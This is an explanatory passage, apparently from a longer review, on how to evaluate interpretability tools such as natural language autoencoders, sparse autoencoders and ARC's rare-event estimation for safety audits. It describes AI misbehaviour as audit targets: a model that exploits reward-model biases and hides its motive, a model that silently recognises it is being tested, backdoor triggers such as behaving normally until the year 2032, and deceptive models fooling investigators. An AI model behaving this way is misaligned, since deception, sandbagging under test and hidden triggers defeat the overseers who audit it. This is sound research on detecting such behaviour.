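An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes a description of it, in less than 500 tokens. The reconstructor, a copy without the later layers, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, rescaled to length 1, and ĥ is the rebuilt one, the verbaliser's basic reward is

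reward = −|h − ĥ|²

The verbaliser learns by trial and error which descriptions get more reward, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activations from them. The variance of the activations doesn't change during training, so a higher average reward means higher variance explained.

This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Unmodified copies of the model write nonsense at first, because the verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on short summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be considering at a given point in a text. After this step, the NLAs explained about 30–40% of the variance. They were then trained on the reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from their initial writing style. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance,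 and each doubling of the training raised the variance explained by roughly the same amount.

### Evidence from training and from audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. At several points in training, they tested the NLAs' descriptions on five tasks where they knew what information an activation should contain. In one, the model read roughly 30 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked, and the description had to reveal whether the marks indicated right or wrong answers. Results on the five tasks improved as variance explained rose in all three models, though some gains were small. On a classification task, for example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%.

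The results on the five tasks are the best evidence that training on reconstruction makes descriptions more informative. However, a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five, so the results don't show that the descriptions revealed anything hidden. During training, the descriptions' rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat, and their writing got steadily worse. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest variance explained of the three but did best on four of the five tasks. That may be because Opus 4.6 is a more capable model, but an auditor still can't use variance explained to compare NLAs for different models.

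The descriptions helped in the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before anything in the prompt plausibly hinted at it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data.

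In another case, the researchers gave the model a calculator that wrongly returned 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand, and attribution graphs supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

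The researchers also looked for cases where the model suspected a test without saying so. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that 16% of responses met this criterion in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The share was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users. It also fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic or steered the activations away from evaluation awareness.

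These checks show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this difference may not be a belief that the model is being tested. A model that only detected artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would give the same results.

The most direct evidence about audits comes from the model described earlier that exploits supposed biases in the systems that score its answers. An investigator agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The researchers trained the NLA on generic text that never mentioned the biases, but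 they started from a copy of the misaligned model.

An NLA can help an auditor, but this benchmark doesn't show that a higher variance explained helps more, because the researchers didn't compare agents using NLAs with different scores. They did apply NLAs from different stages of training to nine prompts, and mentions of the hidden motive generally became more frequent as training progressed, with a spike about halfway through that they couldn't explain. The choice of layer also mattered a great deal. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the motive, while NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them. Even a perfect score at the later layer might not have helped the agent find the motive.

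### What happens with longer training

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested more directly whether the score and usefulness rise together. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B with four methods, three times each, and followed all 12 runs for 500 training steps.

Several of their tasks concern things an auditor might want to know but could not learn by asking the model. They used the descriptions to estimate a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written and the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen was nearly always more accurate on these questions when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions therefore revealed information that the model had but didn't use in its answers. (Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with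 a stronger model may have less need of the descriptions.)

In another task, a judge tried to work out from the descriptions whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Qwen saw 30 questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. Bazzani and Mossing removed the last mark to check whether Qwen would have made the same mistake anyway. The other tasks were to find a secret word that a model had learned to hide, name a concept that the researchers had added to the activations, and identify the method behind a mathematical answer that Qwen gave without showing its working.

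Results on every task improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing added concepts and secret words for most of the training, but stopped improving on misleading hints and the age of bloggers. They got worse on mathematical methods and the period of a book, even though the reconstruction reward was still rising.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest a different explanation for each pattern. Where results levelled off, the activation may not contain any more of the relevant information. For example, recognising the effect of a hint requires knowing what the model would have done without it. They cite other work in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, predicted such things no better than reading the transcript did. Where results kept improving, the information probably helps reconstruction and the NLA was still learning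 to report it, so more training might help further.

Where results declined, the activation contains the information, but that information may contribute little to reconstruction. If quoting a phrase from the text improves reconstruction more than naming a mathematical method does, training will favour the quotation, and the 150-token limit on descriptions may leave no room for the method. This is the most worrying of the three patterns for an audit, because the score improves as the description becomes less useful.

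One side experiment shows how much of the score copying alone could achieve. A reconstructor trained on just the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for an NLA that read the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. That NLA quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Its results on most tasks were no worse, so the copying had not yet done much harm. But an auditor already has the text, and a description that repeated it could score well without revealing anything new.

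The more successful changes in the study were to the NLA's input or to what the researchers rewarded. Giving the verbaliser activations from many layers helped it find some of the secret words, but having the reconstructor rebuild several layers had no clear benefit. Claims became much more accurate after a short final stage of training in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When the researchers penalised false claims throughout training, however, the descriptions became vague, which left fewer errors for the judge to find but would have made them less informative to an auditor.

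### Identifying an activation without describing it truly

A false description can earn a perfect reward. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a question about London" for every activation from a question about Paris, and "a question about Paris" for every activation from a question about London. If the reconstructor learns the same swap, it can use these descriptions to identify and rebuild every activation exactly, even though they are all wrong.

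Šekrst and Geld apply this to claims about what a model is doing. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part might be enough for the reconstructor. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reward only to the extent that it changed the reconstruction. To find out which version is true, researchers would have to alter the activation and see whether the model still softened bad news.

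Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some tests of that kind. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the descriptions suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. The experiment supports that particular description, but its evidence would be just as good if the NLA's score were lower.

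Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, deliberately trained an NLA to write falsehoods. They asked Claude to supply false statements for the initial training instead of its best guesses, and then trained the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on reconstruction as usual. The results, with another model judging whether each claim was true of the text, were:

| Initial statements | Variance explained before and after reconstruction training | Plausible claims before and after |
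|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 61% → 70% | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberate falsehoods | 33% → 68% | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same score, though one of them wrote hardly anything plausible. Even in the ordinary NLA, training on reconstruction raised the score but made the claims less plausible.

The false descriptions still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly and stayed vaguely on its subject. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA to write only the paragraph about the final token, and that NLA reached 67%, so this paragraph could account for most of the score.

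Training on reconstruction removes some kinds of nonsense. In another experiment, every initial description ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it was the same for every activation and used up space. A false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so the same pressure does not apply to it.

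These were small NLAs, trained on a fifth as many documents as the standard setup. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, though it explained only 61% of the variance, less than either of Zhang and Turner's NLAs. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme were right, as were 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about details. Its false claims were usually still related to the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, which are more likely to be true.

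#### Telling a true account from a similar false one

Identifying the correct one of two similar accounts of an activation is harder and more useful to an auditor than identifying which of several unrelated conversations the activation came from, which an auditor rarely needs to know. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on both tasks.

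For each of 40 conversations, the test compared the verbaliser's account of an activation with eight accounts of activations from other conversations. The NLA's own reconstructor turned each account into an activation, and the test measured which result was closer to the real activation. The matching account was closer in all 320 comparisons. The reconstructor should have an advantage over a human auditor, because it learned to read the verbaliser's descriptions and the comparison uses the real activation.

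Another language model then made one, two or four claims in each account false while keeping almost all of the wording. In one case, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" in an account of a question about legal compliance. The original account beat the altered version only 56–64% of the time, depending on the number of changed claims, and guessing would give 50%. With one changed claim, the rate was 60%, and the margin of error included 50%.

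The geometry explains the difference. For two vectors of length 1,

squared error = 2 − 2 × cos(angle between them)

Reconstructions from the original accounts were about 22 degrees away from the real activations, a squared error of 0.146. Making one claim false added an average of 0.06 degrees to the angle and about 0.5% to the squared error. Using an account from another conversation added almost 24 degrees and roughly quadrupled the error. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees and about 17% to the error. A verbaliser would therefore lose far more reward for slightly rewording a true account than for getting one claim wrong.

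One weakness of the experiment probably makes the NLA look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumes that the verbaliser's original account is true, but many claims in such accounts are false. Where the rewriting replaced one false claim with another, the judge had no true account to prefer. If only half of the changed claims were originally true, and the judge did no better than chance on the others, it would have been right about 70% of the time on the true ones. The study also covers only one NLA and few conversations, and all the changed claims concern the content of the conversation. Nobody knows whether true claims about a model's plans would be easier or harder to tell from false ones. An auditor can check claims about the conversation by reading it, but has no such record of the plans.

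### Checking claims one at a time

A single score for a whole description can hide which of its claims matter to the reconstruction. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed individual claims in descriptions from a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% made a noticeable difference (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold).

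This is a lower bound, because the reconstructor doesn't reliably respond to information that the activation contains. In a related check, a topic was known to be in the activation, and the method detected it only 28% of the time. If the audit missed claims at a similar rate, the true share would be about 7%, still small. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words. The score apparently depends on a description's general subject and very little on its specific facts.

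Dingeto also found private codes like the swap of London and Paris in a small artificial setting where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. A second reconstructor, trained separately, depended on that wording much less but still responded to the true claims. Comparing two reconstructors could reveal such codes in a larger NLA.

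There is no good evidence of private codes in the larger NLAs so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and variance explained fell only slightly. But these changes test only whether the reconstructor depends on exact wording. If a verbaliser consistently wrote "London" for Paris, the French translation would contain "Londres", and the reconstructor might still decode it as Paris.

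As a remedy, Dingeto proposes checking the claims with separate probes. Many facts are hard for a simple probe to read, so the method also trains the model under study to keep chosen kinds of content readable. On a small Pythia model, the probes then ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training.

The probes also worked on false descriptions chosen to exploit the score. Dingeto took true descriptions and replaced one word in each with a false one, choosing the false word that gave the best reconstruction. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false word. The probes still ranked true claims above these false ones 95% of the time, while probes on a model without the extra training did no better than chance.

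The main limitation for a safety audit is that someone has to choose the content beforehand and have correct labels for it. Dingeto used words in the text, which are easy to label, but nobody has reliable labels for a model's hidden objectives. Developers would also have to train the model for this purpose, so an auditor couldn't apply the method to a finished model. The probes show only that an activation contains some information. In Dingeto's experiments, altering the content the probes could detect barely changed what the model did.

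### The same problem with sparse autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues found a similar gap between reconstruction and usefulness in SAEs. For SAEBench, they trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and compared them on eight measures. These included loss recovered, how well a single feature detects a known concept, how well a language model can use a feature's description to predict where it is active, and how well researchers can remove one concept without affecting others.

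Among SAEs with the same number of active features, better reconstruction did not reliably mean better results on the other measures. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and specific concepts at the same time. It reconstructed slightly less well than the TopK and BatchTopK designs, so a researcher who chose by loss recovered alone would have rejected it, but it did best on five of the eight measures when the number of active features was in the usual range.

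One of those five measures shows why better reconstruction can make a dictionary worse for an auditor. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE could represent a pig with one feature for "mammal" and another for "pig". It can use one fewer active feature by including the mammal direction in the "pig" feature and leaving the "mammal" feature inactive. The reconstruction is just as good and another feature can be active instead, but the "mammal" feature no longer activates on pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption. If this happened to a feature for deception, an auditor who searched for places where that feature was active would miss any kinds of deception that had their own features.

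In most designs, as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, loss recovered generally improved and individual features became easier to describe, but absorption increased and removing a fixed number of features became less effective at removing an unwanted concept. The Matryoshka design largely avoided both problems.

The scores were still somewhat useful. The oldest of the seven designs had the worst loss recovered and did worse on most of the other measures. As with NLAs, much of the improvement came early in training. The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues followed reached most of their final performance on many measures within the first tenth of the data.

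### When a higher score is a useful guide

Variance explained is most informative when it is low. If a reconstructor can recover almost nothing from a description, the description probably leaves out most of what the activation contains, or the reconstructor can't decode the description. To raise a low score, the NLA's descriptions must include basic information about the text, which also helps with nearly every other task. That would explain why performance on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tasks improved together at first. At this stage, a developer can reasonably use the score to find failed training runs or compare settings for the same model and layer.

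The score becomes a poor guide once the NLA can raise it more by quoting the text or refining its wording than by reporting what an auditor wants to know. In those runs, this happened after about 100 steps for some tasks and not at all for others, so there is no general threshold, such as 70%, above which the score stops being useful. Developers can find out when this happens only by testing the NLA at each stage of training on tasks that resemble an audit. They could also keep several versions, since the best one for finding a secret word may not be the best for recognising how a model solved a problem.

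A high score is also a poor reason to believe any particular claim. This matters less when an auditor uses the descriptions as leads. The mentions of Russian in the Opus 4.6 audit were useful because they led researchers to faulty training data, which they could inspect directly. Šekrst and Geld object that such confirmation is easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden objectives, where auditors need it most. They are right that a description can't establish whether a model has a hidden objective, but it can still suggest which experiments to try.

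Finding nothing with an NLA is weak evidence of safety. At a success rate of 12–15%, finding nothing would lower the estimated probability of a hidden objective from 10% to only about 9%. Ten independent attempts would have a 72–80% chance of at least one success, but on average only one or two of the ten reports would be right, and the auditor would have to work out which. Attempts with the same NLA might also all fail for the same reason, such as reading the wrong layer. If a developer raised the NLA's variance explained from 70% to 80%, the success rate might rise or fall, and the developer would have to rerun the benchmark to find out.

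## Whether worst-case measures can replace averages

The simplest way to tell whether an explanation is slightly wrong everywhere or badly wrong in a few places is to score every input separately and report the worst results alongside the mean. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) does this for three published circuits.

One circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to" with the other person's name. Another completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The third, in a small attention-only model, predicts which parameter of a Python function the documentation should describe next.

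To run a circuit alone, the researchers gave every connection outside it the value it would have on a second input for the same task. They combined 1,000 first inputs with 1,000 second inputs and measured the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's for all million pairs:

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
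| Function parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the averages are poor, given that a divergence of 3.8 nats in an earlier example meant giving a 1% probability to a continuation that the model considered 90% likely. But this test was harsher than the original ones. For the name task, the original second inputs differed from the first only in the names, while here the object and the place could differ too. The table is therefore weak evidence about what the published averages had hidden. It does show how far the worst case can be from the mean, since the worst pair for names and function parameters was more than five standard deviations above it.

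The worst inputs were more useful than the numbers. On the name task, many involved romantic objects such as a necklace or a kiss, so parts of the model outside the circuit may become active only in that context. On the function-parameter task, seven of the ten worst cases shared the same second input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the first input didn't contain it. The worst cases on the year task had a less worrying explanation. They paired a number like 94, which leaves few valid answers, with 01, which leaves nearly all of them. In the ten worst, the circuit's most likely answer still matched the model's.

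These were the worst pairs in a random sample, and a deliberate search might have found worse. The name task also used only eight different objects. A sample can still support a claim about how common bad failures are. If researchers draw 1,049 independent inputs, there is a 95% chance that at most 1% of all inputs have a divergence larger than the sixth-largest in the sample. To claim with the same confidence that at most one input in a million exceeds the largest divergence in the sample, they would need about three million inputs. They still wouldn't know how much worse those inputs were.

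*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that average faithfulness can hide failures on single inputs. It describes 2026 research in which circuits traced separately for each prompt of the name task fell into families, so one circuit for the whole task may fit some prompts much better than others. Worst-case scores could also mislead. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each part they selected, instead of only the connections in the circuit. In the paper's own experiments, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so an explanation could pass on its worst inputs because of connections it doesn't include.

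### Proofs about small networks

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others tested interpretations of a small transformer that was trained to find the largest of several numbers. They used their understanding of its internals to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. The Alignment Research Center, which supported the work, discusses it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

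The longest of these compact proofs checks every possible input and gives the exact accuracy. The shortest shows only that accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, a proof that uses more of the network's structure can be shorter for the same bound, or give a better bound for the same length. Proof length and the tightness of the bound therefore test understanding together, because a vague or mistaken interpretation will not yield a short proof of a good bound.

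Checking every input soon becomes impossible as prompts get longer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token prompts. Shorter proofs that avoid checking every input must allow for every way in which parts of the network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the task. Suppose the right answer scores 30 points higher than the next-best answer, and a hundred incidental interactions can each add 1 point to that lead or subtract 1 from it. In the worst case they subtract 100, so the proof can't rule out a wrong answer. If a coin flip decided each sign, they would subtract more than 30 only about 0.1% of the time.

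A proof could use that second calculation only if it established that the interactions don't line up, and it is hard to prove that something has no structure. ARC gives the digits of π as an example. We can reasonably guess that a tenth of them are zeros by treating them as random, but mathematicians considered a proof out of reach. ARC concluded that provable guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, though it saw the compact proofs as a useful step towards alternatives.

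Even a successful proof of this kind only describes an average. It removes the uncertainty of testing only a sample, but to rule out a rare danger it would have to show that the danger never occurs.

### Surprise accounting

ARC instead assumes that there is no further structure until someone points it out, and calls the result a heuristic explanation. In the example of the hundred interactions, this approach would give an estimated error rate of about 0.1%, which would be revised if someone showed that the interactions sometimes line up. For the transformer in the compact proofs, ARC's heuristic estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds from the proofs were.

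Without a proof, researchers need another way to judge whether an explanation is any good. ARC's method, surprise accounting, counts how much luck the explanation leaves unaccounted for. It measures this in bits, where an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p). A correctly guessed coin flip is worth one bit. Then

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

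The first part counts every choice or coincidence the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is for someone who knows the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a logic circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, which is not part of a neural network. Its eight true-or-false inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two. The circuit looks random, but it returns TRUE for all 2^8 = 256 possible combinations of inputs.

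With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is one bit for each of the 256 inputs. An observer might notice that the final gate is an OR gate, which returns TRUE three times out of four on random inputs. This fact takes one bit to describe, since the gate could have been an AND gate. The surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

Next, the observer compares the NOT gates at the 15 pairs of matching positions in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one position in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers the two positions always agree. Describing this pattern takes 15 more bits. The pattern implies that the two halves tend to disagree. Their correlation is −1 at the first layer and shrinks by half at each later layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that both halves are false therefore falls from 25% to 21.875%,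 and the chance of TRUE rises to 78.125%. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or about 91.17 bits, so the total, including the 15 extra bits, has barely changed.

Finally, the observer sees that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this takes seven bits. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this means the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of them must be true, so the final OR gate always returns TRUE and no surprise remains.

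| What the explanation includes | Explanation (bits) | Remaining surprise (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

A table listing all 256 outputs would also predict the circuit perfectly, but it would take 256 bits, as many as having no explanation. Loss recovered is the same for the table and the 23-bit explanation, since both are always right. ARC would accept a table only if no other explanation used fewer bits, as might be true of a network that had memorised facts. To judge whether a better explanation is likely to exist, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect one.

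The total is a sum over inputs, so a single exception can stand out. Suppose a circuit has a million possible inputs and returns TRUE for all but one. If a 23-bit explanation accounts for all the others, the exception adds about 21 bits, mostly to specify which input it is. The total nearly doubles, while the explanation's accuracy falls by only 0.0001 percentage points. But an explanation of a large language model might need billions of bits, and an extra 21 would be as hard to notice as a tiny change in average loss. The sum also counts harmless and dangerous exceptions the same way.

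ARC has since applied the method to real networks, though only tiny ones. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, collects networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One with ten parameters takes two numbers and outputs which is the second largest. It errs on about one in 13,000 inputs. ARC's explanation accounted for its accuracy almost exactly and used about 40 bits. Of these, 14 came from checking the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 from comparing pairs of coefficients, and 22 from the near-equality of two other pairs. ARC considers this a full understanding, because training probably had to do about that much selection to make those coefficients so nearly equal.

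The same approach more or less worked for a network with 32 parameters. It failed for one with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what several of its neurons do and built a larger network by hand that reaches 99%. But most of the other neurons have many strong connections, and the errors in ARC's approximations grew as it tried to explain more of these neurons. ARC could not use what it had learned to estimate the network's accuracy well.

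### Competing with random sampling

ARC now mostly judges an explanation by a more practical test, whether it helps predict a network's behaviour at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs. When the network's average output is estimated from N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by N. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that a method given a suitable explanation can always match this accuracy with a similar amount of computation. The explanation must not be much longer than the network's list of parameters.

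ARC wants the method to be mechanistic, meaning that it relies on the network's structure and never on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose an explanation leads us to expect that a network always outputs 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Ordinary sampling would give an estimated average output of 1. A mechanistic method would count those hundred inputs and keep the original estimate of 0 for all the others until someone found a reason to change it. With a million possible inputs, the estimate would be 0.0001. A deceptive model would benefit if we assumed that untested inputs resemble tested ones, although avoiding that assumption seems perverse for an ordinary network.

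An explanation could satisfy the definition just by stating the right answer. To rule this out, ARC requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. There are too many possible questions for the explanation to list every answer.

The main application is to catastrophes too rare to sample. ARC imagines a detector that labels an output catastrophic only if three independent conditions are all true. Each holds on one input in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is (10^−6)³, or 10^−18. Random sampling would need about 10^18 inputs to estimate this probability. Someone who understood the detector's structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

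ARC's method estimates the probability of a catastrophe, which is still an average because it is the mean of a score that is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The method changes what researchers average and how they calculate it. Variance explained and loss recovered measure how well an explanation fits the network overall, while this probability measures how often the network causes a catastrophe.

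### Estimating rare outputs of language models

ARC first tested such methods on language models in Wu and Hilton (2024), *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task was to estimate how often a small transformer would choose a particular next token given random text of a certain kind, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

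One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output likely and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a trigger appears in one input in a million. Researchers could draw 1,000 inputs from an altered distribution in which it appears in one in ten. They would see it about 100 times, count each occurrence as only 1/100,000, and get the right answer:

(100 / 1,000) × (1 / 100,000) = 1 / 1,000,000

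The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the model's internal activations and doesn't need an example of the rare output. The better of its two versions splits the model's final activation into two parts and assumes that they vary independently. With 10,000 sampled activations, researchers can combine every first part with every second part to get 100 million artificial activations, then count how many would produce the rare output.

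ARC favoured activation extrapolation, but in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* it found that importance sampling worked better. The better of the two extrapolation methods came second, and the simpler one barely beat giving the same well-chosen answer every time. The tests used models with one, two or four layers, random text in which neighbouring tokens were unrelated, and rare events that were each a single token. A developer could block a dangerous token with a filter, but the behaviours that worry auditors are more likely to involve long plans.

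Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) have since presented a framework, in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, for generating rare events, estimating their probability and calculating the error. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to harmful answers. The method uses answers from unsafe versions of a model, created to give harmful answers more often, to estimate how often the original would answer the same query harmfully. This could greatly improve on benchmarks that sample only a few answers per prompt, but the evaluator still has to choose the query.

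### Results without running the network

ARC's strongest result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. They gave each network random parameters and used those parameters to estimate its average output over random inputs.

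Calculating a single unit's average output is a textbook exercise that requires no sampling. If the input follows a standard bell curve and the unit replaces negative values with zero, the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. In a full network, the units in later layers depend on one another and no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore track the units' averages, variances and correlations, along with a limited number of more complicated statistics involving three or four units at a time. They calculate these for the first layer, use them to estimate the next layer's, and continue to the output.

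For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. In theory, the advantage grows with width. It shrinks with depth, and at eight hidden layers the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The published code was also often slower than sampling in practice, because ARC had not optimised it.

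The result most relevant to an audit concerns rare events. The researchers altered the networks so that the output was the probability of a unit exceeding a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, their method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. The same number of random samples would nearly always contain no cases, so sampling is useless here. Their method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities approached one in 57 million.

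A trained network is much harder, because training creates the kind of structure that the method leaves out. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the explanation each time training changes the network. ARC hopes that developers could eventually train a model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe, even if no catastrophe occurred during training. ARC's own 432-parameter network remains a challenge, and ARC says that matching random sampling on it would be a major breakthrough.

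Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. In 2026, ARC started a public contest to improve its methods, which it said break down as networks get deeper. The second phase used random networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

### Missing the worst input

The most direct objection to worst-case measures is that a search may not find the worst case. If importance sampling never produces the dangerous output, its estimate of that output's probability is zero, however dangerous the model is. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

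In some cases, no search could succeed. ARC considers a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a code designed so that nobody can work backwards from it to the input. Finding an input that produces a particular 256-bit hash is infeasible, but anyone who knows that the model computes a hash can treat the output as random and estimate the probability of that hash as one in 2^256. ARC prefers methods that look inside the model mainly because of this, despite the results of its own experiments.

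The example also shows how a correct estimate could mislead an auditor. If someone had built a model to misbehave on one secret input, a random user might have a one in 2^256 chance of typing it, but the person who knew the input could type it at any time. An auditor would need to learn from the explanation that the trigger existed, or estimate the probability of misbehavior on inputs chosen by an attacker.

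Estimates from a model's structure can also fail because conditions are treated as independent unless someone has found a connection between them. In the example of the three conditions, suppose a hidden trigger makes all of them true together on one input in a billion. The probability of a catastrophe is then about 10^−9, and an auditor who didn't know about the trigger would underestimate it by a factor of a billion.

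ARC replies that a connection like this must have a cause in the network, which a good explanation would include. It doesn't expect auditors to find every such cause by inspecting the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and the same could be true of a network. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears. In a personal overview from 2026, an ARC researcher admits that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice for an estimator.

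### Defining the inputs and the harm

Proofs and estimates of this kind need a precise set of inputs and a precise test for harm. It is easy to define "the largest of several numbers", but hard to define "anything a user might type" or "an attempt to undermine oversight".

ARC answers that formal definitions can cover more than they seem to. "The model writes buggy code" becomes precise if it means that GPT-4, given the code and a fixed question about bugs, ends its answer with "yes". Researchers could similarly define a catastrophe using a group of AI systems that investigate each output. But they would then estimate how often the investigators raise an alarm, and a more capable model might deceive the investigators. ARC acknowledges this problem and treats it as a separate part of its research.

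ARC suggests an input distribution broad enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model might encounter in use. The estimate would depend on how the researchers spread that probability. If they made a dangerous situation a thousand times too rare, its contribution to the estimate would be a thousand times too small.

The overview proposes learning the distribution from real data instead. This relies on samples, which ARC's approach otherwise avoids. The overview argues that sampling users' questions would be acceptable as long as researchers didn't judge the model by its sampled answers, because training may have shaped the model to fool people but nothing has shaped the questions to do so. ARC has done very little concrete work on this, and the overview calls the question of what behaviour to aim for the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

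An auditor can avoid some of these difficulties by asking a narrower question, such as whether a model ever sends data to an address outside an approved list. This has a clear answer for each output, so the auditor would not need a formal theory of harm, though the inputs would still be hard to define.

### Explanations that people can't read

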